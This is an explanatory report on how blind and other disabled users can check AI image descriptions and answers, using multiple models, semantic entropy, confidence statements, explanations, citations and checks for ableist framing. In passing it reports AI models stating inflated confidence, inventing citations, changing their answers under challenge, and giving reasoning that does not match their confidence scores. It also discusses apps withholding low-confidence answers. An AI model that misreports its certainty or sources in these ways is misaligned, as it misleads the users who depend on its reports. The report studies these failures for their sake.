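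The fall in perceived reliability is hard to interpret too. Lower trust was appropriate for these pictures because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. But a good warning system should also leave trust high when the descriptions are right, and the study had no set of easy pictures to test this.

Participants looked for errors differently when they had several descriptions. With a single description, 13 of their 24 flags were for missing detail and five were for tentative wording. One participant thought the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because nothing in it sounded like speculation, though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, nearly all flags were for inconsistencies (97 of 101 for the list, and 112 of 118 for the merged description and summary).

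This led participants to doubt some true details that only one model had mentioned. Only some models gave a figure for Romania on the map, so one participant flagged it, although it was correct. Another participant heard about a graph's axes in only one description and said, "It is what I need, but I'm not sure if it is correct." Omitting a detail is different from contradicting it, so the user can ask the other models about it directly, preferably with an open question such as "What does the horizontal axis show?"

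Users can also use disagreements to decide what to check by other means. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. With the bottle in hand, he could have felt its shape and learned which model to distrust.

### Asking the same model again

Software can measure how much repeated runs disagree. Farquhar and colleagues first group the answers by meaning, because comparing the wording would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. The software then calculates the semantic entropy with the formula that Hong and Kacorri's app used for product labels, but uses each group's share of the answers in place of each label's share of the confidence.

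Suppose a user's app asks a model for the expiry date on a packet ten times. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0. If five are March 2027, three are May 2027 and two are March 2021, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The app could read out the date when the entropy is low and ask for another photograph when it is high.

In tests on text questions with models from around 2023, semantic entropy scored 0.79 on a scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It can raise false alarms if it groups answers too strictly. In one case, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged an error, although the answers were compatible.

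Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the software broke them into 150 claims. For each claim, the software generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each one three more times, and compared the results. This approach could help check details in image descriptions, such as the figure for Romania, because it tests each claim directly, even when other descriptions don't mention it.

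Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Ten identical dates have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help in this case. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took trivia and science questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the answers varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, when the model repeated the same error every time.

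Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many that repeated. If this pattern continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and asking the same model again will become a less useful check as models improve.

A model can give very consistent answers without being reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, 50 for each question in each test. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Newer models get more of these questions right.

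Agreement was a better sign of correctness on the mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on the science questions, which had four options, because guesses coincide more often when there are fewer possible answers. The same should apply to questions about pictures. Two models guessing at random whether there is mould on a piece of cheese will agree half the time, but two models guessing a six-digit code will almost never agree. For comparing answers, "What is on the surface of the cheese?" is therefore a better question than "Is there any mould?"

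Some training methods could make agreement between a model's runs a weaker sign that its answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers, without any information about which were right. On kinds of chart it hadn't trained on, its runs then agreed more often, but its majority answers became 10 to 27 percentage points less accurate.

Users who repeat a question should do so in a new chat, as some people in Perera and colleagues' spreadsheet study did.

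### When different models make the same mistake

Asking a second model can expose some errors that the first model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Other studies have found much more overlap, and even moderate overlap makes agreement between models much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

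Suppose three models each misread 10% of expiry dates, and their errors are independent, so one model's mistake makes the others no more likely to fail. All three are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of dates and wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Even if they always gave the same wrong date when all three failed, the share of unanimous answers that were wrong would be only

0.1 / (72.9 + 0.1) = 0.14%.

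Now suppose that all three models share half of their errors. On 5% of dates, they all give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the print is faint and a 3 looks like an 8. On the other 95%, each model still makes its remaining errors independently, at a rate of 5 / 95 = 5.3%. All three are then right on 0.95 × 0.947³ = 80.8% of dates, and the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is about

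5.0 / (80.8 + 5.0) = 5.8%.

| Out of 1,000 dates | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are right | 729 | about 808 |
| All three give the same wrong date | at most 1 | about 50 |
| The models disagree | at least 270 | about 142 |
| Of the first model's 100 errors, the number that cause a disagreement | at least 99 | about 50 |

Each model is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is now about 40 times more likely to be wrong. It is still more reliable than a single model's answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. The user also sees fewer disagreements, so the models seem more trustworthy even though comparing them catches fewer errors.

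Correlated errors are mistakes that several models tend to make on the same items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured them in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice text questions. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

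The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies. Two closely related models, the image model Llama 3.2 90B and the text model Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A user who consults two apps may therefore be consulting nearly the same model twice, and apps don't always show which model they use.

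Kim and colleagues' 60% and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and gave the models a few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, let the models answer in their own words, and counted only errors that both models repeated every time. Neither figure measures the share of errors that two apps would have in common when reading a blind person's photographs.

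Models that interpret images have correlated errors too. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them, from eight families of related models, on three sets of questions about pictures. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were equivalent to only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. Errors overlapped most within a family, but models from different families also tended to fail on the same questions. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right but the others outvoted it.

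Combining the models helped most with reading text in pictures, which matters a lot to blind users. A vote weighted toward the better models got 85.9% of these questions right, compared with 82.9% for the best single model. The gain was only 0.4 percentage points on general questions about everyday photographs, and the vote did slightly worse than the best model on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Using one model from each family worked nearly as well as using all 17 on two of the three question sets. For a user with time for only two or three apps, it makes sense to choose ones that run on models from different companies.

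The newest systems can also fail on the same questions. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 medical cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. The researchers picked cases they expected to mislead AI models, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates. Across all the cases, two systems gave the same pass or fail result 74.4% of the time, only moderately more than the 66.8% expected if they had failed independently.

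One case shows how partial disagreement can mislead. A woman with a knee replacement had pain after a fall, and most systems wrongly diagnosed a fracture near the implant. Some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. A merged description might read "a fracture in the thigh bone or the shin bone", which would show listeners that the location was uncertain but suggest that the fracture itself was certain.

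Models can also share a convention that doesn't fit the question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On one question, all four gave the energy per mole, which is the usual practice in chemistry, when the expected answer was per gram. Similarly, another app would misread the work deadline that Seeing AI misread if it also followed the American order for dates.

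Going with the majority doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

A poor photograph is another likely source of shared errors. If glare hides the first digit of "150 mg", every model receives an image that shows "50 mg". A second model may repeat the mistake, whereas a new photograph from a different angle might show the missing digit. Changing both the photograph and the model should catch more errors than changing only one, though no study described here has tested this with blind people's own photographs.

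### Time, money and listening

Every extra answer takes more computing power. The prototype by Chen and colleagues needs nine descriptions, a merged version and a summary, so it makes at least 11 requests to AI models where an ordinary app makes one. Semantic entropy needs about ten answers to a short question, plus the work of comparing their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls this amount of computation high and proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less. An app can send its requests at the same time to reduce waiting, but it can't start merging until the slowest answer arrives.

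For a screen reader user, listening can be the greater burden. At 300 words a minute, one 150-word description takes half a minute to hear, and nine take four and a half minutes. The listener must also remember the earlier ones. Thirteen of the 15 participants in the prototype study said the list contained too much information. Eleven liked the summary best because they could hear the main differences without going through every description. Some found even the merged description overwhelming, and four preferred no percentages or counts.

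Frequent disagreement is also a burden on users. In the chart study, at least one of the eight styles produced a different answer for 59% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model, so an app that warned about every difference would interrupt users more often than not. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could report which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. All four agreed on only 31.8% of the symbols in their fast mode and 43.8% when they took longer to reason. Apps therefore need to rank disagreements by importance, for example by putting a difference over the dose on a medicine box before one over the colour of its lid.

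Automatic comparison can be worthwhile even if it catches no more errors than comparing apps by hand. In the earlier example of the printed invitation, checking with a second app took 15 minutes and prevented an average loss of 5 minutes. If software did the comparison and the user needed only 1 minute to hear the result, the check would save 4 minutes on average.

The evidence on how people use these comparisons comes from people who are blind or have only light perception. For someone with brain fog who asked for a summary because the original was too long, nine summaries could make the problem worse, and even a merged one might be too much. A Deaf employee might benefit more easily. If two captioning programs transcribe the same recording and one writes "can ship" where the other writes "can't ship", the employee knows which sentence to ask a colleague about.

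## Confidence statements, explanations and cited sources

Comparing nine descriptions takes a lot of computing and listening. It takes less of both to add information to a single answer, such as a confidence statement, an explanation of how the system reached the answer, or a link to a source. This information helps only if it is accurate, the user can perceive it, and it leads to better decisions about what to rely on.

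### What calibration means

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a well-calibrated model, which is one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. When such a model says it is 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. A model that says it is 80% sure but is right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

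A calibrated figure can still be useless. Suppose two apps each read the addresses on 100 printed invitations, and each gets 90 right.

| | Stated confidence | Addresses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A, all photos | 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| App B, clear photos | 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| App B, poor photos | 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Both apps are perfectly calibrated, but only App B's figures show where most of the errors are. In the earlier example, where a wrong address wasted 200 minutes, a blind user's 15-minute check was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 15%. App A's user would never check. App B's user would spend 300 minutes checking the 20 doubtful addresses and save 600 minutes by catching about three of the six errors.

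A good confidence figure therefore gives users the error rate that they otherwise have to guess from how an answer sounds.

### How the wording of a caption affects trust

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) is the main study of confidence wording with blind people, though it predates today's multimodal models. The researchers first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures. Microsoft software had captioned the pictures, and phrases such as "I'm 98% sure" or "I'm not really sure but I think" showed its confidence. Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers warned participants that some would be.

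Participants mostly trusted the captions anyway, and explained away those that didn't fit the tweets. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that her side should prove wrong the people who say "our best days are behind us". The picture with the tweet showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described it, without much confidence, as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided that the caption would make sense if the skateboarder was an old man. She would probably have shared the picture, although she had said that she trusted the captions only 50% and that her daughter confirms pictures before she shares them.

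A New York Times tweet asking why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people included a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other. Software captioned it as a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the player might be gay. Another said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet. He expected the software's mistakes to be near misses, so he underestimated how wrong it could be. He had also noticed the confidence statements and called them the least useful information he had heard.

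MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users. Each heard ten tweets with captions in one of four wordings:

| | In numbers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses being right | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" | "I'm really confident that's a cat" |
| Stresses being wrong | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

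Wording made no detectable difference to overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. It did affect ratings of the four captions that didn't fit their tweets, all of which were at least partly wrong. People who heard about the chance of error rated their trust in these captions 1.8 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.0 among the other participants. They rated the captions' helpfulness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8. Expressing the chance in numbers worked about as well as expressing it in words.

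These are small differences in opinion, and nobody had to act on a caption. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's ratings of four captions as if they came from four people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The wording seems to have strengthened doubts that people already had. When a caption fitted its tweet, stressing the chance of error didn't reduce trust, and it slightly raised the helpfulness rating, from 3.8 to 4.0. MacLeod and colleagues welcome this because people relied more on captions that made sense. But one of those captions, under a tweet asking for wildlife photographs, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. Blind users most need help with plausible errors like this.

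Better wording of a confidence statement can't correct an inaccurate confidence estimate. The software assigned 98% confidence to the label "horse" for a picture of an alligator on a golf course. One version of the experiment worded this as "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### One score for a long description

The captions in that experiment were single sentences. Chen and colleagues point out that one score can't cover a paragraph that mixes reliable and unreliable claims. A model may correctly identify a picture as a bar chart, misread the highest price as $284,359, and add the opinion that the chart looks polished.

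Suppose a description makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, with independent errors. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An app could truthfully report either 95% or 60%, but the listener could not tell from either figure which claim to doubt. Scoring each claim separately would solve this, but the listener would have to hear ten numbers. A more practical design would mention only serious doubts, such as "the dose may be wrong because the print is blurred".

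Some people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues wanted something similar. One suggested phrases such as "less certain", with a marker on the doubtful text in a document. Another said a low score would save time, because they would know to find someone to read the document to them. An app had identified a third person's cat as a rattlesnake. They thought that from "10% rattlesnake" they could at least have guessed that something about the fur had caused the error.

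Others saw little use in confidence ratings. One didn't want to spend time on extra information: "Either it's working or it's not working." Another objected that the app has no basis for a score because it can't compare its reading with the original document. This is only partly right, because developers can test an app on documents whose text they know and measure how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence. The results apply only to similar documents and photographs.

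### How well current models express uncertainty

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions, so their confidence figures are least reliable where users most need them. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly on trivia, reasoning and reading questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%. On the easiest questions, they were often underconfident. In the hardest version of a task that involved predicting how long people live, they put the chance that their guesses were close enough at 34%, when the true chance was about 10%.

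Newer models vary a lot. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was newer than many of the others. It is a small model, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. An app that runs on a small model to save money may therefore give poor confidence figures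 even if the company's best model gives good ones.

The most accurate model isn't always the best at declining questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* covers more recent models on a factual knowledge test that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right (68%), but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

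These tests use mainly or only text, and photographs add a further problem. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each. The photographs were clean, blurred, tilted, darkened or otherwise degraded. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was between 87% and 90% in every condition. It correctly named about 99% of the clean photographs but only 22% of the darkest ones, which is no better than guessing. A totally blind cook may not know that the kitchen light is off, and this model's stated confidence would not reveal this.

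Developers who run a model themselves can also read the probability it assigned to each piece of its answer. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this internal probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the internal probability scored above 0.9 in most conditions, while the stated confidence usually scored close to 0.5. But on the darkest photographs, the internal probability scored only 0.62. Ferdous recommends checking the photograph before the model processes it. A program can measure brightness directly, and a message such as "Too dark, turn on a light" tells the user how to fix the problem. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly recommends that designers turn confidence into suggestions people can act on.

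Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Qwen3-VL models from about 42 percentage points to 10. But a model that can estimate its confidence may not mention its doubts unless someone asks. When Elavsky and Bearfield had ChatGPT and Claude describe and redraw a chart about theft, neither model expressed any uncertainty. When questioned later, Claude listed details it wasn't confident about, though it had treated all of them as close to certain before.

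### Explanations that blind users can perceive

Explainable AI refers to methods that show why a model gave a particular output. Grad-CAM, a common method for pictures, produces heatmaps. A sighted shopper whose app misidentifies a carton might see from the heatmap that the model relied on a sign behind it. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) explains that heatmaps exclude blind users, who can see neither the picture nor the colours on top of it. Putting the heatmap into words solves only part of the problem, because "the model relied on the upper left" means little to someone who doesn't know what the camera captured there.

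Written explanations are easier to make accessible because users can hear them or read them in braille, but they can be wrong or dwell on unimportant details. Few researchers have worked on alternatives. Choudhury searched four leading venues for accessibility and human-computer interaction research. Of the 147 matching papers, only five dealt with explaining AI to disabled people, and Choudhury knew of five more from elsewhere.

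Deaf and hard-of-hearing people face a smaller gap, because many explanations of sound are already visual. A captioning program can mark words that have low confidence scores. If it marks the word "can" in "we can ship in May", a Deaf employee knows to ask whether the speaker said "can't". If a wrong word gets a high score, the program doesn't mark it, and the employee has no reason to ask. Deaf-blind people can't read these marks unless the program also sends them to a braille display.

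Choudhury proposes that AI models consider which parts of a description the user can check with senses other than sight. For a description of "a square glass jar of dill with a green label, best before March 2027", an app could point out that the user can confirm the shape and the glass by touch and the dill by smell. The colour and the date would need another kind of check. What a person can check also depends on where they are. Someone at home knows what is behind the jar, but may not know what is in the background when they are in the street.

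This would save users from having to work out what to test, and it would show them which details they are taking on trust. But Choudhury presents it as a direction for research and has not tested it. The app would also need information about what each user can perceive, because conditions such as diabetes can damage both sight and the feeling in a person's fingers.

Designers may also choose details that blind people don't use. *Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) studied software that hides private objects in photographs but sometimes hides the wrong thing. According to a published summary, most blind participants found an object's colour, measurements and distance of little use for noticing such errors. Colour meant least to people who had been blind from birth, and two different objects can have the same measurements. Participants preferred to hear the object's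 name, any text or logo on it, and what was around it, which they could compare with what they knew about the room.

### Explaining what an AI agent has done

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a product, filling in a form and paying. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, argue that agents make the lack of accessible explanations more serious. A sighted person may see that an agent has chosen the wrong item and stop it. A blind person may hear nothing until the agent has finished, and an error in an early step can affect all the later ones.

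Sakib and colleagues have so far interviewed six blind and low-vision people about identifying objects and making decisions with AI. Participants wanted a short answer first, with the option to ask for more, and preferred conversational explanations. One gave the example of asking "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and being told that, on a closer look, it was maroon. Such questions let users challenge the app, but the revised answer isn't necessarily right, because models often change their answers when challenged.

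Participants also tended to blame their own photographs for errors, as blind people in earlier studies did. Sakib and colleagues therefore want apps to show whether a problem comes from the photograph or the model. They recommend that agents report each step, including which tools they used and where they acted without checking, and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

These recommendations are sensible, but the interviews weren't about agents, so they don't show that such explanations help people catch agents' errors. If an agent mistakes the wrong tablets for the right ones and puts them in a shopping basket, its own confirmation will name the right ones. The user should instead hear the product name, dose and price taken directly from the shop's checkout page.

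### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A screen reader can read this text, so it seems like a good way for a blind user to check an answer, and it can sometimes expose a mistake. For example, if a model writes that a carton must be Horizon Organic because the label includes the word "organics", a user who knows that other brands use the word will see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

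But written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined models that describe what they see in a picture, reason about it, and then rate their confidence in each part from 0 to 10. If the ratings reflected the written account, changing the account should change them. When the researchers varied parts of it, Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence ratings for what it saw stayed nearly the same in about 64% to 73% of cases. For a version trained to give better calibrated ratings, they stayed nearly the same even more often, in 70% to 79% of cases. A user who reads a careful account followed by "9 out of 10" could easily assume that the score reflects the account, when a different account would often have received much the same score.

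Reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Huh and colleagues, blind and low-vision raters said that detail made answers more believable, and reasoning adds a lot of detail. But Chen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people less likely to rely too much on AI. The effect probably depends on whether the explanation contains something the reader can test. A sighted person can check "the label has a blue border" by looking at the label, while a blind person has to take it on trust.

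The reasoning may also be missing. A model can answer without writing any out, and an app may not show what the model writes.

### Whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

Unlike a confidence score or a written explanation, a link to a source gives the user evidence from outside the model. This helps only when a document can answer the question. No web page lists the contents of someone's kitchen cupboard, although the manufacturer's page can help once the user has scanned a barcode.

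Some cited pages don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. Deep research agents search many pages and write a report with citations. A broken link is at least easy to notice, because it fails for anyone who opens it.

Checking whether a real page supports the claim takes more work. The same paper cites a test in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. That test assumed that every cited page existed. If 10% of links are invented and 80% of the rest support their claims, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of citations are sound.

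*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found lower citation accuracy, between 40% and 80%, in AI search engines and deep research agents, including versions of Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. The systems and questions differ between studies, so the figures don't show a trend. Many statements had no support in any of the listed sources, and answers to debated questions were often one-sided. Checking the links wouldn't reveal that one-sidedness, because every cited page might support its claim while pages that disagree are missing.

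A long list of sources isn't a sign of accuracy either. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when research agents searched more, their reports became less factually accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed the same. A reader who finds that a few links work may therefore be reassured even though the report is less accurate.

### Whether the user can get through the source

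A genuine, relevant source doesn't help a user who can't read it. A screen reader speaking 300 words a minute takes ten minutes to read a 3,000-word page, so listening to ten such pages in full would take 100 minutes. The user can shorten this by jumping between headings, if the page has proper ones, or by searching for a keyword, if the page uses the same word as the answer. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of text, in which case the user needs OCR, which can misread the figure they want to check.

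Someone who uses AI because of a reading disability may have the same trouble reading the sources it cites. A link to a research paper would have been of little use to Mia when her brain fog made papers too hard to read. A dyslexic person might manage one paragraph, or listen to it with text-to-speech software, but not search ten pages for the right one.

An app could reduce this work by quoting the supporting sentence next to each claim and linking to its exact place on the page. An ordinary program should copy the sentence or confirm that it appears there word for word, because a model can invent quotations as easily as web addresses. Even an accurate quotation might not support the claim. For example, "Take with food" might come from a leaflet's section on tablets when the user has the liquid. Including the heading and the sentences on either side would help, though users would have a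 little more to read.

No study described here has measured how long disabled people take to check AI citations or how many bad ones they find.

### Who does the extra work

Confidence statements, explanations and sources all leave users to decide whether to trust an output, which some people want. One of the six Twitter users in the 2017 study preferred to hear more even if some of it was wrong: "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not." Another would have had more confidence in captions that gave less information but were always right.

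The objection is that these aids leave users to deal with the product's faults. Someone who lacks the time or means to follow an explanation or open a source gains nothing from it, and may trust the answer more just because it comes with one. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues, considering cases where AI repeatedly gets people's race or ethnicity wrong, didn't care why it happened and wanted the developers to fix it.

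Making users less confident doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested forecasts with and without a display of their uncertainty. People felt less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. The study used visual displays and wasn't about disabled users, so for them it only suggests caution.

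The app could instead act on its own confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it answers. In the invitation example, App B could refuse to read the 20 addresses it is only 70% sure of. Its user would then hear 80 addresses with four errors instead of 100 with ten, but would lose 14 correct addresses. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* generally advises designers to withhold low-confidence results if confidence is known to match quality. A sighted person who gets no answer can look at the card, but the app's doubtful reading may be the only one a blind person living alone can get that day.

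Dey and colleagues suggest letting the user or the situation determine how cautious an app is, with more caution for medical, financial and navigation questions and less for casual use. They also want the app to announce failures and low confidence in a form that doesn't depend on sight, because a blind user may not notice that a reply has stalled or stopped halfway. For a medicine label, a cautious app could withhold a doubtful dose, explain that glare covers the number, ask for another photograph and offer to call a person if the second is no better. The user would still have to take the photograph, but would not have to work out that the first answer was unsafe.

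## Ableist and exclusionary framing as a kind of error

An answer can have well-calibrated confidence and genuine sources and still demean the people it describes. Suppose a blind person asks an app about a photograph of a blind man at a café counter, and the app replies, "Despite his blindness, a brave man manages to buy his own coffee." The man is blind and he is buying coffee, so checking the facts would reveal no error.

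### What the terms mean

Ableism means treating disabled people as lesser, or their lives as a defect or a lesson for others. It can affect decisions as well as descriptions. For example, *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which GPT-based screening of CVs penalised disability-related credentials. Exclusionary framing is wording, imagery or omission that demeans or leaves out any group, including women and older people, even when each stated fact is true.

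The café photograph shows how this differs from other faults:

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "A man with an umbrella buys coffee." | Compare the sentence with the photograph |
| Insult | "A useless blind man buys coffee." | Read the words |
| Bad style | "In this image, one can observe a man in the process of buying coffee." | Read the words |
| Exclusionary framing | "Despite his blindness, a brave man manages to buy his own coffee." | Ask what the sentence assumes about blind people |

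*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) describes two models of disability that help explain such assumptions. In the medical model, disability is a personal deficit to correct. In the social model, it arises when an impairment meets barriers in society, such as a flight of steps with no ramp. Disabled people use the term "inspiration porn" for stories that present them mainly to inspire non-disabled people. The café sentence is a small example, because it praises a blind man for something nobody would praise a sighted man for.

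### Examples from disabled users

Mia, the character with brain fog, found an exclusionary error in a ChatPDF summary. According to Glazko and colleagues, the summary made a paper seem to recommend consulting caregivers instead of chronically ill people during design, because caregivers "can provide valuable insights". Comparing the summary with the paper would reveal the error. But caregivers often do have useful insights, so a reader with only the summary might find the advice sensible. Jennifer Mankoff, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that such subtle errors are some of the "most insidious".

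Ally, who cannot form mental images, wanted an illustration of happy people with various disabilities for a proposal. Midjourney kept showing them at a party, even when Ally asked for no party. One picture included a detached hand resting on a detached artificial leg, an error that anyone who could see the picture would reject. The party scenes are harder to object to individually, because disabled people do go to parties. The problem appears only across the whole set, which never shows a disabled person happy at work or at home. Glazko and colleagues add that Ally may have had a particular picture in mind, which could explain some of the failed attempts.

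Two of the blind people interviewed by Adnin and Das, Noah and Gina, asked ChatGPT for a story about a blind person travelling to a new country. It called the traveller "courageous" and "resilient". Because the traveller was fictional, there was no fact to check. Noah found the words stereotypical, though "not a major deal breaker", and could imagine blind friends replying that "we're not all courageous". Three other participants had asked chatbots for information related to blindness and received sympathy, such as "I'm sorry, you're blind".

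Image descriptions can also rely on stereotypes about gender. One of these participants, Carla, noticed that Be My AI treated short hair as a sign that someone was a boy. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), three other users reported wrong guesses, one of them about a person whose ponytail was hidden. Someone who knows the person can correct such factual errors, but nobody has a reason to question a correct guess based only on the same stereotype. The app could say "a child with short hair" instead, but users in the same study valued details about people's identity and appearance.

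Outputs can also exclude people by omission. Daisy asked ChatGPT for a story about a disabled person going on an adventure. She recalled that the story introduced a family of adventurers with one disabled member, "and that person stayed home".

### From early chatbots to newer models

An earlier study examined such framing more systematically than Adnin and Das, who did not set out to measure how common it is. For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled people. Many were blind or had low vision, and others had difficulties with mobility, hearing, speech or memory. Each group gave a chatbot requests such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task" and discussed the results.

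The chatbot mentioned wheelchairs far more than most other signs of disability, and its disabled characters often needed rescue or wanted someone to fix them. In one story, a man in a wheelchair could not cross a street without a ramp until a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs succeeded as a comedian and bought "two new legs". In a third, friends told a wheelchair user that he couldn't play basketball, which is also a factual error, since wheelchair basketball is an established sport.

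Participants preferred to describe the stories with words such as "simplistic" and "unrealistic", and rarely called them offensive. One said, "I would say it broke my brain." In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked them to rate responses on scales such as "toxic" and "insulting". Participants thought these terms were still necessary but too blunt, and suggested 33 others, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy". They worried most that the chatbot would confirm what people already believed about disability.

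That chatbot is now far out of date, but tests published in 2025 and 2026 have found similar patterns in newer models. Bombieri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write 1,080 social media posts as disabled people and compared them with about 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users. A program that scores emotional tone rated at least 96% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. The models favoured words such as "grateful" and "journey", while the Reddit users wrote more about pain, doctors and jobs. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it wrote as a person with depression.

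Some of this gap may come from the setting. People often visit forums because they have a problem, whereas the models had to introduce themselves, which encourages a cheerful tone. In a second comparison, which largely avoids this difference in setting, the models wrote more about careers and entertainment when similar requests did not mention disability.

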